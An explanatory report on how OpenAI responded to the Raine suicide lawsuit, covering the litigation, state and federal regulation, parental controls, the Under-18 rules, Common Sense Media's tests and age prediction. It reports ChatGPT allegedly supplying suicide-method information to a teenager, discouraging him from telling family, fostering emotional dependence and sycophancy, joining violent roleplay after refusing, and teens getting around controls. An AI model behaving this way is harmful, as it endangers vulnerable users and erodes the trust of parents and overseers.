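# How OpenAI responded to pressure over teenagers' safety: parental controls, age prediction and adult content

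## The Raine lawsuit and the pressure on OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit concerned their son's conversations with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. In the months that followed, OpenAI introduced parental controls, special rules for teenagers and software that estimates a user's age. It also promised erotica for verified adults, but shelved that plan in March 2026.

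By August 2025 OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users, 67.7 million of them in the United States, according to a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Those totals are not broken down by age, but the Pew Research Center has surveyed teenagers about their use of ChatGPT. In 2024, 26 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used it for schoolwork, twice the share of the year before. In autumn 2025, 59 percent said they had used it for any purpose.

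OpenAI's terms of use in mid-2025 set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18, but the company asked for no proof of either. A 14-year-old could open an account alone. A parent who knew about the account had no parental controls to set, and OpenAI did not alert parents when something was wrong.

### The complaint

The Raines filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their account, in Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025), draws on the chat logs they found on Adam's devices after his death. No jury has tested their account.

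Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. In October he used it to study California's driving rules, and he asked it about universities and careers in medicine. Late that autumn he started writing about loneliness and about feeling nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT responded sympathetically and encouraged him to say more. In December he wrote that the possibility of suicide calmed him, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find that thought comforting.

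The family alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, and ChatGPT continued the conversation. The family also alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from the people around him. After he wrote that he was close only to his brother and to ChatGPT, its reply ended "Still listening. Still your friend." When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice his plans and stop him, ChatGPT discouraged it. Five days before his death on 11 April 2025, he wrote that he did not want his parents to blame themselves, and ChatGPT offered to help him draft a note to them.

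The lawyers attribute all this to the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They object that it stored personal details between conversations, imitated human empathy and was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter and agree with users. They also allege that Altman brought the model's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. As evidence of sycophancy, they quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but this is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, after Adam's death.

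The family brings seven causes of action. The first four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a maker is responsible for a defective product however careful it was, while under negligence the plaintiff has to show a lack of reasonable care. The fifth claim is brought under California's Unfair Competition Law. The sixth, for wrongful death, concerns the parents' own loss, and the seventh, a survival action, covers claims Adam could have brought had he lived. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

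### What OpenAI's monitoring flagged

OpenAI's moderation software estimates the probability that each message and uploaded image contains self-harm content, among other things. The family's lawyers argue that the company therefore had a running record of Adam's decline. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the family filed in October 2025, counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 in ChatGPT's replies. The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April. By March, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning, and its memory included his age, 16.

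No conversation was ever cut off, the lawyers say, and no alert went to his parents.

The trend in these numbers is hard to explain away, but they are less uniform than the lawyers make them sound. Slightly more than half of the flagged messages scored 50 percent or lower, so a system set to act only on confident detections would have had far fewer occasions to step in, though 23 is still many. The last photograph that Adam uploaded, on the night he died, scored zero for self-harm. That supports the claim that the product was defective but is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI's systems recognised the crisis as it unfolded. The lawyers write only that an analysis of patterns across whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which leaves open whether OpenAI had run one. They also give two figures for the volume of messages, more than 300 a day in one passage and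 more than 650 in another, perhaps because the larger figure includes ChatGPT's replies.

### The alleged loosening of the self-harm rules

The October amendment added a more serious accusation, that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide before Adam's death. The evidence is a series of published instructions for how OpenAI's models should behave.

OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 listed self-harm among the inappropriate content that ChatGPT should refuse, with an answer such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour. In conversations about mental health, the assistant was now to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 12 February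 2025. The new list of disallowed content did not include suicide and self-harm, which came under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations, with an instruction to try to prevent imminent harm.

Edelson PC calls the result a contradiction because the model had to keep talking about self-harm while not encouraging it. The firm points to Adam's use, which grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. That timing fits the accusation, but his distress was also deepening over those months, and the numbers alone cannot separate the two causes.

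The documents confirm the changes in wording but are less clear on what the changes meant. The 2022 rule covered "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", and the lawyers read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which is broader than the text. The February 2025 version still barred the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so if ChatGPT supplied Adam with methods, it broke both the old rules and the new ones. The family needs to show that the instruction to stay in the conversation made such a breach more likely, and that OpenAI knew it.

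What OpenAI knew could affect damages as well as blame, because California allows punitive damages where a defendant acted with malice. Malice includes conscious disregard for the safety of others, which the lawyers allege. They also dismiss the parental controls that OpenAI had launched by then as cosmetic, because the company had not restored the refusal rule. As a model for ChatGPT, they cite an open letter of 17 September 2025 in which a group of clinicians recommended an immediate message at any expression of suicidal thoughts. The message would state that ChatGPT is not human and direct the user to someone they trust or to 988, the American crisis line.

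### Long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post titled "Helping people when they need it most" that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI said it planned to improve how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

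In test results that OpenAI had published three weeks earlier, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on refusing self-harm instructions when testers gave it a single harmful prompt, but 73.5 percent in conversations with several rounds. The family's lawyers infer that before launch OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, the setting least like Adam's use of it.

The family's lawyers use the admission to help show that OpenAI knew of the problem. In the same filing, they also call it a distraction from the changed rules, and say that in Adam's logs ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. The two positions are compatible but would require different remedies. Better training and limits on long sessions would address safeguards that wear out over a long conversation, but if the rules themselves were at fault, OpenAI would have to change them.

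### OpenAI's defence and the family's reply

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). According to the filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also cited messages in which he described significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used ChatGPT.

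The company also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its protective measures.

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work, and that OpenAI had no explanation for the replies Adam received in the last hours of his life.

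Much of this dispute is over emphasis, since both sides are reading the same logs. The same record can contain both more than 100 referrals to help and the replies that the family quotes, and the family had already conceded in the original complaint that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources. Outsiders cannot check how often the referrals came at the moments that mattered, because OpenAI filed the fuller transcripts under seal. OpenAI's terms-of-use argument looks weaker, at least on parental permission, because the company had made no attempt to find out whether a 16-year-old had it.

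### What a jury would have to find

Before a jury considers any defect, the court must decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because strict product liability does not cover services. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have disagreed on similar questions. A California judge held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state assessed the features of several social media platforms individually. The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over another teenager's suicide. In 2025, the federal judge in that case treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, but the ruling does not bind a California court. If the court rules that ChatGPT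 is a service, the negligence claims would survive, but the family would have to prove carelessness.

The Raines claim a design defect under both of California's tests. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. They argue that an ordinary consumer would not expect a homework aid to become a minor's confidant and then discuss suicide methods with him. Under the second test, once a plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

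Showing that a safer design was possible would help the family's case. Their lawyers say one is already in use, because ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text and refused when Adam asked for a picture of a public figure. This argument is harder to make for a language model, whose individual replies do not follow from particular lines of code. National Law Review cites Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, on how little developers know about why a model produces one answer over another. The comparison with copyright also supports the family only partly, because a rule that blocks a book's text is simpler to write than one that distinguishes a dangerous question about suicide from a cry for help.

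For failure to warn, the jury would have to find that OpenAI knew or could have known of the danger, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have changed what happened. The Raines say they would have monitored or stopped their son's use of ChatGPT with a warning. OpenAI's blog post is relevant to whether the company knew of the danger, but it appeared four months after he died, which leaves open how long the company had known.

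Causation is the hardest element to prove. The family must show that the defect, or the missing warning, was a substantial factor in Adam's death. It need not be the only factor, so an earlier history of suicidal thoughts does not defeat the claim by itself. But a factor does not count if the same harm would have happened without it, and OpenAI uses evidence about Adam's earlier years to argue that it would have. The chat logs cannot establish what a boy already at risk would have done without months of these conversations, so the jury would have to decide.

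OpenAI could also try to end the case before trial on other grounds. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, but the judge declined at that stage to accept that the output was speech. Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what third parties post, is another possible defence, though ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model.

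### ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431

In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked the California courts to assign their cases and *Raine* to a single judge for the pretrial stages, a procedure called a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted it for 12 cases on 3 February 2026 and paused them all until a coordination judge took over. The pause barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints, so the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for the others.

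Sources differ on the number of cases. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) gives 13, possibly because it includes a case that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice. In March, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) described an initial batch of 10. By a hearing on 24 July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Microsoft had also become a defendant by then. In August Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the proceeding, appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

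The total had reached 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in discussions of Stoic philosophy, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he wrote about killing himself. If the allegations are true, they matter beyond this case because the conversations took place months after OpenAI introduced its new protections for teenagers.

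At the start of December, it was still in dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and the press had reported no trial date for *Raine*. Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

### Regulators, legislators and the states

Government pressure began within weeks of the Raines' suit. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. On 16 September Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified about the harms of AI chatbots before a Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI announced its plan to predict users' ages the same day.

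On 13 October 2025, the day before Altman's announcement about erotica, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on chatbots and minors and vetoed another. The signed bill, SB 243, covers "companion" chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. Operators must have a procedure for handling suicidal messages. For users they know to be minors, they must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break and take steps to block sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue. The vetoed bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by keeping minors from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Newsom objected that such a broad restriction might amount to a ban on minors' use of these tools. Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced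 the GUARD Act, a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age.

State attorneys general sued later, on a different legal theory. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when the company had reason to know otherwise. The states cite, among other examples, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app and guardrails that users can easily get around. They also accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting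 children's data without proper consent or adequate checks on who was a child.

A deception claim depends on what OpenAI told customers and what it knew, so the states may be able to win without showing what caused any one death. Bernard and Hendrix compare this approach to the states' earlier campaign against Meta, which ended in a settlement in August 2026. With Florida's case included, nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

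## Parental controls and the rules for teen accounts

On 29 September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT. They work only if a parent and a teenager each have an account and both agree to link them.

### Linking accounts

A parent and a teenager can link their accounts when either one sends an invitation and the other accepts it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The parent can then change the teenager's settings from their own account. At launch, linking also turned on a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn the filter off.

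The other settings are optional. A parent can schedule quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and can disable voice mode, image generation or memory, which carries details from one chat to the next. A parent can also stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations, which it does by default. In July 2026 OpenAI added a control for Study Mode, in which ChatGPT gives students hints and questions instead of finished answers.

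Parents have no routine access to their teenager's chats (Storyboard18, 2025). This protects the teenager's privacy and may make some teenagers more willing to link accounts, but parents then depend on OpenAI to recognise when something is serious. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, but the alerts and restrictions stop, according to Bitdefender.

### How a parental alert works

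OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager on a linked account may be thinking about self-harm. When it finds them, a small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company shares only what it thinks the parent needs to know to protect the teenager, and the alert does not include full chat logs.

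OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that this was better than staying silent. At launch it was still working out when to involve the police or emergency services, for example if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. In July 2026 it also began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It said fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger should not trigger an alert.

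This partly addresses the Raines' complaint that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages and nobody told his parents. But the system would have alerted them only if they had known about the controls and Adam had agreed to link his account.

### Early tests and ways around the controls

Experts told Consumer Reports that the controls were easy to evade. A teenager could open another account with a different email address, use ChatGPT without logging in, or word requests to get around its restrictions. Parents are notified only when a teenager unlinks an account, so they may not find out about a second account if the first stays linked.

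The controls also sometimes failed when teenagers were not trying to evade them. Movieguide, a film review site for families, reported that ChatGPT sometimes made images after a parent had disabled image generation, and did not always send an alert after a troubling conversation. Zhu of the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit group, ran tests on a simulated teen account for *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* and found delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content.

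Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that reviews media and technology for families, tested the alerts in October 2025 and found that they frequently arrived more than 24 hours late. It said OpenAI had made real progress but rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, partly because its safeguards still weakened in long conversations, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in August.

The number of families using the controls is unknown. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky, who write for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, argued that parental controls fail to help most families, who either do not understand them or never set them up. They based this on experience with social media. Torney had called the same controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch announcement.

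### The Under-18 Principles

Rules for ChatGPT's own behaviour can protect teenagers whose parents have never set up parental controls. Curry (2025) reported in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* that in December 2025 OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec and released guides to AI for teenagers and parents. OpenAI describes four commitments behind its work on teen accounts: to put safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers as teenagers, and be open about how its models should behave.

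OpenAI tightened its rules for teen accounts in 2026. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), in addition to blocking romantic or sexualised roleplay, ChatGPT should now avoid romantic language, avoid encouraging emotional dependence, and never imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* quotes more detailed text from the rules. Under the rules, ChatGPT should not enable first-person sexual or violent roleplay with a teenager, even if it is not graphic or explicit. It should not imply that it has a body, for instance by describing gestures or physical presence. It should also not help a minor hide symptoms or messages from a trusted caregiver.

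The wording on friendship is softer. ChatGPT should "take extra care not to initiate relational framing", such as calling itself the user's friend or suggesting that it has feelings for them. This rule is meant to prevent replies like the message to Adam Raine that ended "Still your friend". But it leaves unclear how ChatGPT should respond when a lonely teenager starts such talk.

### What ChatGPT for Teens added

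On 18 August 2026 OpenAI brought these protections together as ChatGPT for Teens. This set of instructions, filters and interface features runs within ordinary ChatGPT on every teen account. In 2025 OpenAI had told parents that linking accounts was the most effective way to get a teenager into its age-appropriate settings. The content filter is now on by default without a linked parent, though alerts still require one.

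Much of the launch concerned schoolwork. ChatGPT can now suggest Study Mode when a user seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment. A parent or teenager can schedule Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode. OpenAI also added quizzes and interactive diagrams.

OpenAI announced parental alerts about eating disorders, reminders to take breaks, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and warnings before a teenager uploads a sensitive image. It also began publishing tests of how its models handle difficult requests from users under 18. The eating-disorder alerts went live on 10 September, more than three weeks after the announcement. The Youth AI Safety Institute criticised OpenAI for not telling parents when each feature became available.

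Teenagers can also choose ChatGPT's voice and style, including how warm and enthusiastic it is. Torney and Radesky saw a possible conflict with the Under-18 Principles, because a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally even if ChatGPT never claims to have feelings.

### Common Sense Media's before-and-after test

The Youth AI Safety Institute began testing ChatGPT on teen accounts on 13 July and repeated its tests after the launch, from 25 August to 28 September. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half before the launch and half after, using the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts in both rounds.

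Before the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, then recorded what each reply contained.

| Replies to the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
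| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Referrals to hotlines and professionals fell sharply, but the share of replies with at least one resource dropped by only three percentage points. ChatGPT offered no resource in almost a quarter of these cases before the launch and in just over a quarter after it. That left coverage far below the Institute's standard of 95 percent for the most severe harms.

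The share of replies giving a hotline also varied widely by topic. It fell from 63 to 3 percent for depression and from 64 to 32 percent for psychosis, but rose from 4 to 58 percent for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, it fell from 88 to 77 percent, while the share with any resource stayed at 88 percent. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, though the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one.

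The reviewers judged much of ChatGPT's advice clinically sound, and some of it better than before. For example, it refused to help with extreme dieting and recognised signs of physical danger. But only 13 percent of its replies to the crisis prompts included a question after the launch, down from nearly all of them before. The earlier questions often checked whether the user was safe. Replies were also about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level on matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

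These results cannot show that ChatGPT for Teens caused the decline. As the Institute acknowledges, the two rounds took place one after the other, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. The Institute also did not measure how often its scorers agreed, although that matters less for a simple question such as whether a reply names a hotline.

OpenAI disputes the trend, saying its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Both findings could be true, since the Institute used a fixed set of prompts and the mix of real conversations changes. But outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has not published data on individual safety features.

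### Roleplay, friendship and homework

ChatGPT refused every direct request for sexual or romantic roleplay, both before and after the launch. But when a tester wrote as if they and ChatGPT were already a couple, it sometimes answered as the partner. It also sometimes said it would not take part in a violent scene, then took part anyway in the next sentence, even though the rules banned even non-graphic violent roleplay.

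The rules on friendship made little visible difference. Testers ran 168 prompts about relationships and growing up on accounts for ages 13 and 17, and most replies after the launch were functionally identical to the earlier ones. ChatGPT still described its own favourite colours and hobbies. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same words it had used in the summer. It usually suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

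Some of these replies do not clearly break the Under-18 Principles, because the testers often started the personal talk themselves. The replies are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's promise, in its public summary, that ChatGPT would not imply that it had feelings.

The study features were easy to avoid. With Study Mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91 percent of runs, but ChatGPT then completed the assignment in all 80 of them. Before the launch, it had done so in about 80 percent of runs. During Study Hours, a teenager could leave the mode by deleting a short tag from the message. OpenAI told Fried that this was deliberate, because the education experts and teenagers it had consulted favoured flexibility over a lock. That explanation does not apply to Quiet Hours, which OpenAI presents as times when ChatGPT cannot be used. Testers got around them by changing a device setting.

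Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

### The dispute over the alerts

To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent account. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All the teenagers they played were explicit about the danger from early on. No parent account received an alert within the hour that OpenAI aims for, or later.

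Four alerts arrived during the wider crisis tests, two before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and two after it. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account over several weeks, and the psychiatrists thought 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. The two alerts came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them at crisis level, and received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both arrived within an hour of testing on those topics, but neither included the time of the conversation, and no more followed as testing continued.

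The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a build-up of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis without triggering an alert.

OpenAI objected that the new accounts had not been ready. Before publication, it told the Institute that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it later added this requirement to its help pages. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

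The testers found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), writing from inside the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that alerts also failed on accounts linked for well over three hours.

OpenAI's objection weakens the test of new accounts, particularly because the Institute does not say how many had passed the three-hour mark. But it does not explain why an account in use for weeks produced an alert three days late. The Institute's explanation is also less certain than the failures themselves, because the accounts that produced alerts had longer histories but were also paid, while the new ones were free. Until OpenAI updated its help pages, a parent who linked accounts during a crisis could easily have assumed that the alerts worked immediately.

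The Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work. OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards perform in practice.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses its industry funding and says it has full editorial independence. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but not decide the rating. Funding from OpenAI would be more likely to soften a verdict than to produce one this harsh, although Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter laws, which could incline it toward a harsh verdict.

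### The Teen Safety Blueprint and California's new law

OpenAI had been trying to influence those laws since the previous autumn. On 6 November 2025 it published the Teen Safety Blueprint, which it hoped lawmakers would use when writing safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025). In it, OpenAI argues that AI companies should estimate users' ages in ways that protect privacy and apply teen protections when in doubt. OpenAI also says they should have specific rules for users under 18, offer parental controls and design products with teenagers' well-being in mind.

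OpenAI had already launched or promised most of this, so a law along these lines would have required it to change little. The company was also offering lawmakers an alternative to the ban on AI companions for minors that the Senate was then considering.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media were at first opponents in California. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Common Sense Media co-sponsored a 2025 bill that OpenAI's lobbyists fought and Newsom vetoed. Each organization then planned its own ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on children's use of some AI systems.

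On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it would require companies to use technology to determine users' ages, give parents control over their children's use of AI, and ban advertising aimed at children. It would also bar chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in children or simulating romance with them. Other child-safety groups thought the protections were insufficient, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

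A bill in the legislature overtook the joint ballot measure. In March, Common Sense Media endorsed new legislation from Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). OpenAI later backed the resulting bill, SB 1119, and told Gizmodo that the bill built on the company's work on the ballot measure. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents thanked the legislature in a statement from the California State Senate.

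Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that SB 1119 sets time limits for minors' use of chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental-health resources. When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and companies may be liable if they fail to act. Parental alerts, which OpenAI introduced voluntarily, are becoming a legal duty in California. But the duty applies only to threats the software detects, so a company won't alert parents to a crisis its software misses.

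Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that late amendments narrowed the situations in which families can sue. Altman had contacted Newsom about the bill, but it is unclear whether that affected the changes. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI praised lawmakers for preserving teenagers' access to educational features, including "responsible uses of memory". The Raines' lawyers blame memory, among other features, for Adam's dependence on ChatGPT.

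## How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI can apply its rules for teenagers only to users it knows or believes to be under 18. In September 2025 it announced that it would build software to estimate users' ages, rather than rely only on the age they gave when they signed up.

### Three aims in conflict

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) explained the decision as a choice between three aims. The first is privacy. He compared conversations with ChatGPT to those with a doctor or lawyer and wanted similar legal protection for them, with exceptions for serious misuse and threats to life. The second is freedom for adults to use ChatGPT as they wish within broad limits. An adult who asks for flirtatious talk, or for help with a short story that depicts a suicide, should get it.

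The third aim is to protect teenagers. Altman put their safety ahead of their privacy and freedom because the technology is new and powerful. ChatGPT would refuse to flirt with teenagers or write the story for them. If a teenager was suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

These aims conflict because OpenAI needs information about every user, including adults, to decide which of two sets of rules applies to them. Altman acknowledged that asking for identity documents in some cases or countries would be a "privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile.

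OpenAI also faced opposing pressures over how warm its chatbot should be. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that OpenAI changed GPT-5 in August after users complained that it had lost its warmth. Later that month, the Raines sued OpenAI over that same warmth.

### The signals and the default

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, while preparing to allow adult content, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI puts users who give an age between 13 and 17 straight into a teen account. For everyone else, the software estimates whether the user is under 18.

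OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI has not explained how much each signal counts.

None of these signals is conclusive. A teacher may ask about middle-school homework every evening, and a new account has almost no history to examine. The estimate can also change, so OpenAI may treat an account as an adult's for months and then switch it to a teen account. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. The account stays open, with teen restrictions and no advertising.

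OpenAI has weakened its promise about users whose age is uncertain. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle, and said that when it was not confident it would "default to the under-18 experience". In January it promised "a safer experience" instead. By October it had told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that until then users get added content protections that are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens. A 13-year-old who enters an adult's birth date could therefore use ChatGPT for up to two weeks without the full teenage rules, even if the software eventually gets the age right.

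People can also use ChatGPT without logging in, which leaves no account history to analyse. OpenAI says it gives these users a more protective version by default. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

### Age verification through Persona

An adult wrongly flagged as a teenager can leave the teen account by proving their age to Persona, an outside company. The user selects "Verify age" in the account settings, and Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If it asks for both, it checks the date of birth and compares the selfie with the photograph on the document. Users may cover the document's identity number.

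OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and that OpenAI never receives either. OpenAI does receive the user's date of birth or an estimate of their age, which is more than the yes or no described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, an early report on misflagged adults. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has verified the user's age.

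In November 2026, age verification was still not open to everyone. Adults could use it at any time if an updated prediction had moved them into a teen account, but availability for other users varied by account. The mobile app showed the option to some people who were not eligible, which OpenAI described as a temporary fault.

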